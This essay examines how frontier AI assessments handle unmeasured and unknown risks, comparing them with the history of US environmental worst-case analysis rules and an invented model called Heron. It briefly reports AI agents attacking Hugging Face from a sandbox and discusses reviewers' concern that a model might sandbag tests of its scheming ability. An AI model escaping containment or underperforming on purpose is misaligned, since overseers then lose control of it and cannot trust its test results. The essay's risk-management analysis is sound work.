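# Missing information and unknown risks in the assessment of frontier AI models before release

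## What can be missing when a model is assessed before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Before releasing one, its developer normally carries out a pre-deployment assessment, a study of the harms the model could cause and of the safeguards against them, and bases the release decision on it. The first company policy describing such assessments dates from September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Laws in California and the European Union now require the largest developers to have a documented process.

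No assessor has all the information the study requires. Some gaps would take a week's work to close, while others nobody knows how to close. How the assessor should respond depends on the kind of gap, and the kinds are easiest to see by following an assessment from start to finish.

### The steps of an assessment

Risk management standards from older industries divide the work into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) catalogues what remains unsolved for AI at each stage. In practice, developers do this work in seven steps.

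The assessor begins by naming the risks, and companies name different ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers foreseeable risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It lists four risks: cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In METR's comparison, Meta's policy covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks, while Google DeepMind's adds manipulation and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI itself keeps two lists. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical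 risk under its own policy, yet manipulation is on the list it keeps for regulators. The lists may change again, since OpenAI plans another revision, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Risks that nobody has identified are harder to account for than known risks that one company leaves off its list. Assessors consult published catalogues of AI risks and databases of past incidents, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many of these databases depend on voluntary reports, so they favour incidents that drew public attention, and they cannot include accidents that have yet to happen. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that a full list of hazards before operation begins, which traditional safety engineering relies on, is infeasible for AI because new capabilities and risks come to light only after testing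 that resembles deployment.

The next step is to work out how each risk would turn into harm. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modelling as writing out step-by-step scenarios from a model's abilities to a concrete harm, in enough detail to estimate the probability of each step. Suppose a criminal group of moderate means attacks small businesses with ransomware, and uses a model to harvest email addresses, generate the malicious code and write convincing messages. The modeller asks how much time and expertise the model saves at each step, and how many more attacks succeed as a result. Nuclear engineers can estimate the probabilities in such a scenario from decades of operating experience, but no relevant record exists for loss of control, so those estimates have to come from expert judgement.

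An assessment can be missing a pathway to a known harm, as well as a number. Campos and colleagues give the example of long context, the ability of newer models to take in very long documents during use. An assessor might assume that an AI system helps a would-be weapon maker through what it learned in training. But a model with a long context can also help with material it first reads in the conversation, so the assessor has to revise the analysis.

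Developers then test the model, mostly by setting it tasks that show what it can do. The results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. If testers allow the model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than later users will have, its score will be too low. For this reason, OpenAI treats a one-time result as a lower bound on the abilities that may emerge in real use.

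Few public tests exist for some capabilities. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) matched the questions in a set of public benchmarks to the thirteen capabilities that European rules single out. It found only five questions on autonomy and none for three other capabilities, including self-replication and the ability to do AI research. Developers also run their own tests, so the gap is probably smaller inside the companies, but outsiders could do little to check their conclusions with public tools.

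Other tests are inconclusive. Anthropic (2026), explaining the third version of its safety policy, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick, easy tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of laboratory work to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

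The assessor compares the test results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve policies that METR compared have such thresholds. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Tests don't measure this directly, so their scores are only proxies. A low score can help to rule out that the model has reached the threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Sometimes the threshold itself is missing. OpenAI describes its whole approach to manipulation, and most of its levels for loss of control, as exploratory.

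Developers can choose safeguards such as monitoring, software that blocks dangerous requests, and limits on who may use the model, but many of these are recent, and Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence that they work severely limited. Another safeguard is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which OpenAI trains and tests models. After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

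Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards, and somebody has to judge whether it is acceptable. Campos and colleagues propose that society, or failing that the developer, set a tolerance in advance, ideally as probability times severity per unit of time. The US aviation regulator, for example, allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. No AI developer had explicitly set such a figure when Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025. Even with a set tolerance, an assessor needs a good enough estimate of the risk to compare with it. If a harm would kill 10,000 people and the assessor can say only that its yearly probability is between one in a million and one in a hundred, the expected toll is anywhere from 0.01 to 100 deaths a year. The assessor then can't tell whether the risk exceeds a tolerance of one death a year. A safety margin, which is a gap kept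 between the measured risk and the highest acceptable risk to allow for error, helps when the error is modest. European guidance calls for one, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, restrict it, delay it or stop. Developers increasingly defend this decision with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic explains its reasoning in periodic risk reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has rules on their content and outside review. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient, which in effect means that the company has missed no important route to harm. That claim may be right, but it differs in kind from a test score, and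 Ziosi and colleagues warn that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

### Unmeasured risks and unknown risks

An assessment can leave a risk unmeasured or unknown. A risk is unmeasured if somebody has named it but its size is not established, because nobody ran the test, the result was inconclusive or no valid test exists. A risk is unknown if nobody has named it, so nobody can plan a test for it. Anthropic's report discusses "unknown" misalignment at length, but the risk counts as unmeasured here because the company has named the possibility and looked for signs of it. Long context is closer to the border between the two, because an assessor could have tested for the harm without thinking to test long context as a route to it.

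Unmeasured risks differ in how much effort a developer would need to measure them. For some, that effort would be proportionate to the harm at stake. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes one such case. The company had judged that its model Astra might reach the critical level of cyber capability. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded that Astra does reach that level.

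Other risks are too expensive or too restricted to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that comprehensive studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive, and constrained by law and ethics. According to the report, it is unclear whether existing evaluations under- or overestimate the risk. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, since OpenAI says that nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

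A third group of risks has no valid test, meaning one that measures what it claims to measure. Manipulation is the standard example. OpenAI is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it, and thinks monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than evaluation before release.

The limits of what an assessment can practically find change as methods improve. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for research into efficient ways of inferring that a model has rare or suppressed abilities, and any success would bring some risks within reach of an ordinary assessment. The limits also depend on who sets them, since a developer with a launch date has a motive to call a test too costly.

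### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model called Heron in ten days. A proper test of the model's cyber abilities would take an outside team three weeks, so the company skips it.

For biology, the company does run a trial. Forty people without laboratory training attempt a harmless procedure that resembles part of making a pathogen, half of them with Heron's help. Nine of the twenty with Heron succeed, compared with six of the twenty without it. The difference is 15 percentage points, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 points worse to about 45 points better, so Heron may help a great deal or not at all. A trial large enough to tell would take a year and cost more than the company is willing to spend.

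The assessors find no manipulation test that specialists accept, and they say so in writing. The company releases Heron. Some months later, two hundred small water utilities are independently using it to plan maintenance. Heron gives them nearly identical schedules, so they all take pumps out of service in the same dry week, and several towns lose their water supply. In this example, nobody inside or outside the company had ever described such a failure.

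The company could have measured the cyber risk with a short delay, but did not. The biological risk was unmeasured because a conclusive trial cost too much, and the risk of manipulation was unmeasured because no valid test existed. The pump failure was an unknown risk. It seems obvious in hindsight, as unknown risks often do, but that is weak evidence that anyone would have thought of it in time.

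### No evidence of danger, and evidence of no danger

On release day, Heron's makers could truthfully have written that their assessment had found no evidence of severe danger from any of the four risks. For three of the four, it had found none because nobody had tested for them.

A clean result is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have failed the test. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model is dangerous after a clean result is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)], where *p* is the chance before testing that the model is dangerous and *d* is the chance that the test catches a dangerous model. If the chance of danger is 20% before testing, a clean result on a test that catches nine in ten dangerous models lowers it to about 2%. A clean result on a test that catches two in ten lowers it only to about 17%, which is close to the 20%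 it would be with no test.

Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming (covertly working against its developers). In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers challenged this argument. They objected that the tests observed behaviour on particular tasks, while the safety claim was that the model lacked an ability, and that DeepMind had not proved that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). They added that behavioural tests of a system whose workings nobody can inspect cannot by themselves support a decision where the stakes are very high. It is debatable whether this standard, which they took from safety-critical industries, suits every release, but it is harder to dispute that the safety claim went beyond what the tests observed.

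A missing test is not evidence of danger either, and an assessor who treats every missing test as a warning will hold back harmless models along with dangerous ones.

### What the assessor can do about a gap

There are five ways to respond to missing information. The assessor can obtain it by running the missing test or paying for a larger trial before the release decision. The assessor can assume the worst, as OpenAI has done by treating a threshold as crossed when it could not rule out that a model had reached it. The assessor can leave out speculative risks and study only reasonably foreseeable harms. The developer can approve the release now and work out the safeguards afterwards. Or whoever decides on the release can withhold approval until the evidence is good enough, as OpenAI did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

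Few people object to obtaining information when it is easy to get. People disagree about the other four, and the first debate among all of them took place in environmental law. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, in force in the United States since 1970, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it carries out or approves a major project that would significantly affect the environment. The statement describes the project, its likely effects and the alternatives, including not going ahead. The agency publishes a draft, takes comments from the public and other agencies, and responds to them before it decides. It must consider the harm, but it may still approve the project.

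Agencies studying dams, oil ports and pesticide programmes soon found effects that nobody had measured, including some that could not be measured. Since the 1970s, regulators and courts have disagreed over what the law should require of agencies in such cases. These agencies had one advantage in that they were often judging somebody else's project, whereas the assessor of a frontier model usually works for the company that wants to release it.

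## The case for worst-case analysis when information is missing

Between 1979 and 1986, federal agencies in the United States had to follow a rule for cases where information was missing. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act, issued it in 1978 as section 1502.22 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Lawyers called it the worst-case rule, although worst-case analysis was only its last step. CEQ repealed the rule in 1986, and the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the Act itself does not require a worst-case analysis. But some environmental lawyers have continued to argue for the rule's return.

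### The rule of 1978, step by step

The rule applied when an agency writing an impact statement about significant harm found that relevant information was missing or that the science was uncertain. The agency had to disclose the gap, then decide whether the missing information was essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives. If it was, and the overall cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. The text reprinted in the Federal Register (1985) does not define "exorbitant", but CEQ explained that "overall" costs include more than money.

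When essential information was exorbitantly expensive to obtain, or when nobody knew how to obtain information important to the decision, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of possible harm. If it still wanted to go ahead, it had to add a worst-case analysis to the statement and indicate how probable or improbable the worst case was. CEQ added the words about improbability after commenters on the draft worried that agencies would give remote disasters too much prominence.

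Under such a rule, the makers of Heron, the invented model described earlier, would have had to run the cyber test, because three weeks is hard to call exorbitant. If the cost of a conclusive biology trial counts as exorbitant, they could have released Heron without one, but only after describing the worst that a novice might do with the model's help and indicating how likely that was. They would have had to do the same analysis for manipulation, because no valid test existed. A developer could not have substituted a worst-case analysis for a test that it was able to run.

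Whether the analysis is required depends largely on how the words "essential" and "important" are interpreted. Rosenbaum (1984), in *The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation*, suggested that an agency can skip the analysis if its result could not reasonably change the decision-maker's plans, and must do it if the result could clearly affect the decision. He admitted that many cases fall between the two.

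### What the courts made of it

The leading case concerned permits that the Army Corps of Engineers issued in 1980 for an oil terminal in Galveston Bay, Texas. The terminal would receive supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons (a measure of carrying capacity), while the tankers then using the bay averaged 50,000. Almost all of the state's commercial fishing depends on fish that spend part of their lives in the bay. The Corps modeled the first 24 hours of an average spill and concluded from this that any spill would have a minor impact on the bay as a whole. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, wanted a study of what would happen if a supertanker lost its entire cargo. Everyone in the case agreed that this could happen, and that no scientific method could follow such a spill for more than a day.

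The Corps argued that so remote an event needed no analysis. The trial court agreed, and added that the Sierra Club had not shown an accurate method for doing one. The Fifth Circuit ruled against the Corps in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983). It said the rule did not exempt remote events. An agency had to state how improbable the worst case was, and the decision-maker could then give it less weight. The court also rejected the demand for an accurate method, because the rule required the analysis only when accurate information was unobtainable. The Corps could use what it knew about the bay's tides and currents to make projections beyond 24 hours. Those projections needed some base of information, but did not have to meet the standard of the rest of the statement. The court did not forbid the port, but the Corps had to add the analysis before issuing the permits.

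The main uncertainty at Galveston was how bad a spill would be, but in the Oregon herbicide cases it was whether there would be any harm at all. The Bureau of Land Management sprayed forests near Medford every year to help the timber grow. Its 1978 impact statement covered fourteen herbicides but discussed the human health effects of only one, Silvex. For the others, the Bureau noted that it knew of no adverse effects. After the Environmental Protection Agency suspended Silvex, the Bureau went on spraying with the rest, including 2,4-D. One of the Bureau's own experts admitted that scientists were unsure whether 2,4-D causes cancer. The Bureau's note was therefore true but unhelpful, like the clean report on Heron.

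The Bureau argued that it did not have to consider harms it judged improbable. In *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983), the Ninth Circuit held that an agency may not omit a worst-case analysis only because it believes the worst case is unlikely. The court also rejected the argument that federal registration had settled whether the herbicides were safe. The government asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. The Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* described the duty to reassess herbicides approved by another agency as an "unprecedented and illogical expansion" of the law. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

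Meanwhile the Bureau had written a worst-case analysis for its Eugene district, and opponents challenged that as well. The Bureau lost again in the Ninth Circuit's *Save Our Ecosystems v. Clark* (1984). The court said that an agency must consider a spectrum of events, from improbable catastrophes to milder, more likely harms, and that the analysis had to start from the assumption that the herbicides were not safe. According to Rosenbaum, the Bureau had assumed that some level of exposure does no harm. Courts normally defer to an agency's choice between competing scientific opinions. But in a worst-case analysis, as he read the ruling, an agency may make an assumption only if every worse assumption would be unreasonable. The evidence on the herbicides was so mixed that one could reasonably assume no dose was safe, so the Bureau had to assume it.

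This went further than the Galveston decision. An analyst who takes the most pessimistic defensible view of every uncertain number can end up with a scenario in which several unlikely things all go wrong together. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described a Forest Service scenario in which a helicopter accidentally sprays a person, who then drinks tainted water, eats tainted food and walks onto sprayed land. The Forest Service found that such a person could be in significant danger, and its spokesman said such exposure was rare. The rule required both the possible harm and its likelihood because a reader needs both to make sensible use of the scenario.

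Courts applied the rule to safeguards as well as to harms. Elsewhere in Oregon, the Forest Service planned to cut timber where logging could cause landslides and destroy fish spawning grounds. It assumed it could prevent the slides, although its past attempts had failed. Rosenbaum reports that a district court ordered the agency to disclose this uncertainty and analyse the worst case. An AI developer that relies on a new, little-tested filter to block dangerous requests is in a similar position.

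An agency could sometimes postpone the worst-case analysis. The government wanted to sell oil leases off Alaska before studying the worst possible spill, and an appeals court allowed this because the government could still refuse to let the buyers develop the leases. Rosenbaum took the ruling to mean that the analysis can wait until the last decision at which the agency could still avoid the worst case. For a developer that publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), that decision is the release, because anyone can then copy the weights.

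The rule applied only when information was missing, so it did not cover some very dangerous projects. For example, a dam's collapse could kill thousands of people, but an agency that already had enough data about the collapse to make a reasoned decision did not have to do a worst-case analysis.

### The defence of the rule

In 1983 CEQ proposed guidance that would have limited the analysis to "reasonably foreseeable" harms. It withdrew the proposal the following year after strong criticism, including from Yost, who had led the drafting of the regulations as CEQ's general counsel. In *Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (1983), he argued that a probability threshold would exclude the cases the rule was meant for. If a nuclear plant had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, nobody would build it, and no special analysis would be necessary. The analysis is useful when the disaster is improbable,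 because that is when people are tempted to go ahead. Nuclear plants had a fine safety record, he wrote, but people would still be wary of putting one in the middle of San Francisco because of what could happen.

He also thought the word "remote" had two meanings. Noise on an uninhabited island is remote because it bothers nobody, and an agency can reasonably ignore it. The loss of a supertanker's cargo is remote only because it probably won't happen. An agency that ignores the spill for that reason leaves out the main argument against the port.

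Yost's most persuasive example came from nuclear regulation. Regulators had long maintained that a "Class 9" accident, an improbable one with severe consequences, was too unlikely to consider. One happened at Three Mile Island in 1979, without loss of life. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required impact statements to cover such accidents and required evacuation routes around the plants. The regulators had known about the risk but had been too confident that it was improbable. A rule that let them omit whatever they considered improbable would not have corrected that mistake.

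Finally, Yost argued that the rule placed little burden on agencies. They filed 1,033 impact statements in 1981, including drafts and supplements, covering fewer than 500 projects. Only a small share of these raised a worst-case question, and courts had published fewer than five decisions about it in four years. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because a count of court decisions leaves out the work agencies did on analyses nobody challenged, and because Yost was writing before the rule had its largest effect. The rule required only a written analysis, but in March 1984 a federal judge stopped all herbicide spraying in the Forest Service's Region Six and the Bureau's Oregon districts until that analysis was properly completed, as the judge recounts in *Northwest Coal. for Altern. to Pesticides v. Lyng* (U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon, 1987). The Forest Service's California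 region ended its own spraying after the ban, according to the Los Angeles Times.

A proper worst-case analysis was difficult but possible to write. In *Oregon Envtl. Council v. Kunzman* (1985), a court rejected an analysis of pesticides for gypsy moths because it was so technical that it broke CEQ's rule on clear writing, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary. In *Northwest Coalition for Alternatives to Pesticides v. Lyng* (1988), an appeals court accepted the Bureau's worst-case analysis for a weed control programme in five states, according to the same publication's summary.

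The defence returned in 2010, when a BP well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. Doremus wrote *A Great Case for Worst Case Analysis* (2010) within two weeks of the blowout, while the oil was still flowing. In its exploration plan of February 2009, BP had called an accidental spill unlikely and predicted that one would do no significant harm, because the site was 48 miles from shore and the company would be able to respond. The regulator accepted this. Doremus thought the main benefit of a worst-case analysis would have been better preparation, and did not claim that it would have stopped the drilling. She argued that if BP and the regulator had had to describe a spill the size of the *Exxon Valdez* spill reaching the Gulf's wetlands, they would have done more to make sure the blowout preventers worked and to plan a rapid response. The head of the Coast Guard defended BP by saying that it is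 hard to plan for an unprecedented catastrophe. Doremus replied that the company and the officials could have anticipated the spill, and had failed to because nobody required them to.

Her argument about preparation is plausible, but a single disaster can't show that it is right. In *Administrative Bulkheads*, a 2021 article about why agencies predict badly, Tsuda objects to using hindsight in such arguments. In hindsight, regulators seem to have worried too much about hurricanes after Hurricane Katrina and too little about blowouts. Critics then called for more attention to blowouts, which may repeat the error of focusing on the most recent disaster. Environmental groups hadn't singled out the risk of a blowout beforehand either.

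Another difficulty with the example is that the 1978 rule applied only if information was missing, and BP and its regulator did not think any was, because they trusted the blowout preventers. In the Galveston case all sides admitted that information was missing, and in the Medford case the agency's own expert did. When an assessor is wrongly confident that nothing is missing, someone else has to find the gap before the rule can apply.

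### Three ways to choose

A worst-case analysis describes the worst case and gives some idea of its probability. Somebody still has to decide what to do, and different decision rules can lead to different choices from the same information.

Suppose Heron's makers are unsure whether the model gives real help to someone who wants to make a pathogen. They could release it without safeguards, release it with safeguards, or wait a year for the conclusive trial. The invented figures below are total costs in millions of dollars, including harm to other people. (Putting a price on deaths is controversial, but any comparison of the options involves some judgement of how bad they are.)

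| Option | Cost if Heron is harmless | Cost if Heron is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguards | 0 | 1,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 20 | 200 |
| Wait a year for the trial | 100 | 100 |

The expected value rule is to multiply each cost by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the lowest total. If *p* is the probability that Heron is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards costs 1,000*p* on average, releasing it with safeguards costs 20 + 180*p*, and waiting costs 100. The first two costs are equal when *p* is 20/820, or about 2.4%. The company should release Heron without safeguards if *p* is below that, add safeguards if *p* is between 2.4% and about 44%, and wait if *p* is above 44%.

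Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcomes here are 1,000, 200 and 100, so under maximin the company should wait. Maximin does not use probabilities, so this holds whether the chance of danger is one in two or one in a million.

The third rule, which the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed, scores each option by a weighted mix of its best and worst outcomes. The decision-maker gives the worst outcome a weight *w* between 0 and 1 and the best outcome the rest. Setting *w* to 1 gives maximin. Release without safeguards scores 1,000*w*, release with safeguards scores 20 + 180*w*, and waiting scores 100. These are the expected-value formulas with *w* in place of *p*, so the choice changes at the same two points. The formulas match because the table has only two columns. With more columns, the mix would leave out every outcome between the best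 and the worst. Even with two columns, *w* expresses how cautious the decision-maker wants to be, so new evidence cannot show that it is wrong, as it can for an estimate of *p*.

If the assessors know that *p* is close to 10%, release with safeguards is the best choice. Its expected loss is 38, compared with 100 for either waiting or release without safeguards. But if the evidence only shows that *p* is somewhere between 1% and 10%, the best choice is unclear. At 1%, release without safeguards is better, with an expected loss of 10 compared with 21.8 for release with safeguards. The company then needs either a better estimate of *p* or a rule that works without one.

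Maximin doesn't require a probability that Heron is dangerous, but it can give strange advice. If waiting cost 199 instead of 100, maximin would still recommend waiting. Compared with release with safeguards, waiting would save the company 1 if Heron was dangerous and lose it 179 if Heron was harmless, which seems reasonable only if danger is almost certain. If waiting cost 201, maximin would recommend release with safeguards instead.

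The advice also depends on which outcomes people have thought of. Suppose a colleague points out that customers who can't get Heron may turn to a rival's model with no safeguards, and that this could do 1,200 of harm. Waiting then has the worst outcome in the table, so maximin favours release with safeguards, even though nobody has estimated how likely the rival's model is to cause that harm. A company that wants to release its model can therefore use worst-case reasoning to justify doing so, if it is allowed to choose the worst case.

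The 1978 rule required an agency to fill in the right-hand column as well as it could, indicate the probability, and weigh the need for the project against the risk. The agency was then free to choose, and did not have to use maximin or either of the other rules. The decision about Eugene came closer to maximin because it fixed the analysis's assumptions at the pessimistic end, but the Bureau could still have sprayed once it had done the analysis properly.

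Treating a threshold as crossed, as OpenAI has done, is a partial version of maximin. The developer assumes the worst about what the model can do, which moves it from the first row of the table to the second, but still releases the model. Some developers also try to measure the right-hand column directly with worst-case tests, though how well this works is disputed.

### When a mistake could not be contained

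Tsuda's own proposal is for cases where nobody has a usable probability. Agencies mostly estimate probabilities from how often something has happened before, and rare or new disasters have little history. Even ordinary forecasts go wrong. Tsuda cites a study of 225 impact statements from the 1970s in which the population projections were off by more than 50% on average.

Tsuda proposes that an agency should study a project more closely when a mistake could spread. He compares this to a ship's bulkheads, the watertight walls that stop a leak in one compartment from flooding the others. If a project might damage a natural system beyond its own locality, the agency would always have to study that damage, and would have to presume it was significant unless it could rationally explain why it wasn't. Felling trees on a building site would count as local, but warming the atmosphere would not. The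 agency could still approve the project, but the extra work and public attention would push agencies towards smaller projects, where they could learn from their mistakes. Tsuda accepts that agencies would give up some worthwhile projects and that the public might overreact to some of the risks.

If the harm from a dangerous Heron without safeguards were 100,000 instead of the 1,000 in the table, and the other figures stayed the same, releasing Heron without safeguards would have the lowest expected loss only if *p* was below about 0.02%. Few assessors could distinguish a probability of 0.02% from one of 0.2%. As the possible harm grows, the decision comes to depend on differences in probability that nobody can measure. It then makes more sense to focus on limiting the harm than on refining the estimate.

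The proposal would need changes before anyone could use it for AI. A popular model runs in thousands of places at once, so nearly every frontier release would count as non-local, and the presumption would not help distinguish riskier releases from safer ones. The presumption could still influence how developers release models, for instance by encouraging them to start with a small group of users. Following a line of American court decisions, Tsuda also excludes harm that occurs through third parties' actions. For AI, that would rule out most of the misuse that developers test for, such as a criminal using a model to write ransomware.

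### Why the rule does not reach unknown risks

An agency could follow the 1978 rule only if it could describe what it did not know, because otherwise it could not judge whether the missing information was essential or what it would cost to obtain. The Corps knew that it could not follow an oil spill past 24 hours, and the Bureau knew that scientists disagreed about a safe dose. Each agency had identified a risk but had not measured it. CEQ's 1981 guidance called for information on "all known possible" consequences, and the Fifth Circuit expected a base of information from which to make projections. Heron's makers could have followed the rule fully for cyberattacks, biology and manipulation without preventing the loss of the towns' water.

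A broader wording might help a little, and CEQ's regulations already contained one. When an agency decided whether a project's effects were significant, it had to consider how far they were highly uncertain or involved "unique or unknown risks". The Ninth Circuit thought this required something similar to a worst-case analysis. But people had already named the risk in that case, which was that herbicides might cause cancer or birth defects. If nobody has named a risk, the phrase could at most oblige the agency to write a full impact statement, and its staff would have nothing to say in it about that risk.

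A stricter wording could require worst-case analysis even when nobody has found a gap in the information. But the assessor can always imagine something worse, and Rosenbaum warned that reading "worst" literally would force agencies to consider an endless series of "what ifs". Courts avoided this by allowing only reasonable speculation from existing information, but there is no such information about a risk that nobody has thought of.

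Tsuda's wording is more useful because the agency starts from what it could damage and does not have to predict in detail how the damage would happen. Heron's makers would have had to list the large systems that might come to depend on their model. They might have included the water supply, and then limited the number of utilities that could use Heron until someone had observed it in use. That limit would have reduced the harm even if nobody had foreseen identical maintenance schedules.

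Still, someone has to think of the water supply, and Heron's makers may have had no reason to, since the utilities began using the model only after its release. If someone does think of it, the risk goes from entirely unknown to vague and unmeasured. The assessors can then look into it, though they would struggle to give the indication of probability that the 1978 rule required.

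## The case for analysing only foreseeable risks

CEQ repealed the worst-case rule because it came to believe the analysis had no natural end. However bad the scenario in an impact statement, a critic could add another misfortune and ask why the agency had left it out. CEQ asked the public about the rule in 1984 and got 161 responses, most of which cited problems with worst-case analysis, according to the Federal Register (1986). One came from Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted his remark that "no one knows how to do a worst case analysis" in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

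Suppose Heron's makers start with a scenario in which a novice uses the model to make a pathogen. They could add that the pathogen spreads easily, that the outbreak starts in a large city, and that the hospitals there are already full. If each addition has a one in ten chance and triples the deaths, it makes the scenario worse but less important, because the probability times the deaths falls to three-tenths of what it was. If each addition multiplied the deaths by 20, the product would double every time, and the most far-fetched version would dominate the decision. The makers have no evidence for any of these numbers, so they can't work out from the worst case whether to ignore the far-fetched versions or focus almost entirely on them.

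*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) collects other complaints from CEQ's notices, including that agencies were spending money on these analyses that could have paid for more useful studies, and that officials who had to balance many interests got little from scenarios they considered fanciful. Masterman, a former acting deputy general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency, thought that compulsory worst-case analysis would make environmental concerns count for less in agencies' decisions.

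CEQ accepted that agencies could write such an analysis, but thought the technique was flawed. It objected in particular to the Eugene herbicide decision, which required the Bureau of Land Management to assume that the chemicals cause cancer, although the Bureau said it had found no credible data that they did.

### The rule of 1986, step by step

The new rule kept the old duties to disclose missing information and to get it if it was essential and its cost was not exorbitant. CEQ now specified that this cost includes delay and staff time, and that it did not want agencies to weigh the cost against the severity of the harm.

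If the agency could not get the information, it had to put four things in the impact statement:

1. a statement that the information is incomplete or unavailable;
2. an explanation of why the information matters for judging the harm;
3. a summary of the credible scientific evidence that does exist;
4. the agency's own evaluation of the harm, using theoretical approaches or research methods that scientists generally accept.

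The summary had to include responsible opposing views, so an agency could not present only the studies that suited it. The agency could then adopt whichever view it found most convincing. CEQ refused to prescribe a method for the evaluation, partly because it might soon be out of date. CEQ expected literature searches and peer review would often be enough.

Besides the worst-case analysis, CEQ dropped two other duties. Agencies no longer had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm while writing the statement, because CEQ thought the official should do this when making the decision. They also no longer had to indicate how probable the harm was, though CEQ encouraged them to do so when they had reliable figures. Dropping this second duty was odd, since one of the main complaints about the old rule was that remote disasters got too much attention.

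Heron's makers would still have had to run the three-week cyber test under this rule. For biology, they would have had to state that no conclusive trial exists, and that this matters because the choice of safeguards depends on whether the model helps novices. They would then have had to report their small trial with its full range of uncertainty, include any outside studies with contrary findings, and give their own evaluation. For manipulation, they could have completed the first three steps, but the fourth would have been difficult without an accepted test.

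### Evidence in place of probability

A 1983 CEQ proposal, later withdrawn, would have excused agencies from analysing harms with an extremely low probability. Even Masterman, who defends CEQ's repeal of the rule, thinks CEQ confused probability with foreseeability in this proposal, since a harm can be improbable and still reasonably foreseeable. Courts had already told agencies to consider some improbable harms because they would be severe.

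The 1986 rule corrected this by defining "reasonably foreseeable" to include catastrophes with a low probability, provided that the analysis is supported by credible scientific evidence, is not pure conjecture, and is within the "rule of reason". Under the rule of reason, which courts had developed in earlier cases, an agency need not discuss remote and highly speculative consequences, but it can't refuse to forecast just because forecasts are uncertain.

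Whether a risk counts as foreseeable therefore depends on how good the evidence for it is, so a one-in-a-million accident with a well-understood cause qualifies. The loss of a supertanker's whole cargo in Galveston Bay would probably have qualified too, since nobody disputed that it could happen. A scenario for which nobody has any evidence does not qualify, even if somebody considers it quite likely.

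This answers much of Yost's objection that a probability threshold would exclude the disasters that need analysis, but it does not help opponents of a project when the evidence is mixed. In the Eugene case, the 1986 rule would have let the Bureau describe the evidence on both sides and then adopt the view that the herbicides were harmless, if it had reasons to.

At a commenter's request, CEQ confirmed that missing information triggers the duty, and that "credible" describes only the evidence an agency may use afterwards. On this reading, an agency can't stay silent about a gap just because it has no credible evidence to fill it. The distinction makes little difference for catastrophes, though, because the rule covers only foreseeable harm, and a catastrophe without credible support doesn't count as foreseeable.

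### A ski resort and the limits of the Act

The Ninth Circuit kept requiring worst-case analyses after the repeal. It reasoned that the 1978 rule had only codified earlier court decisions, so CEQ could not abolish the requirement. The Supreme Court took up the question in a case about a ski resort.

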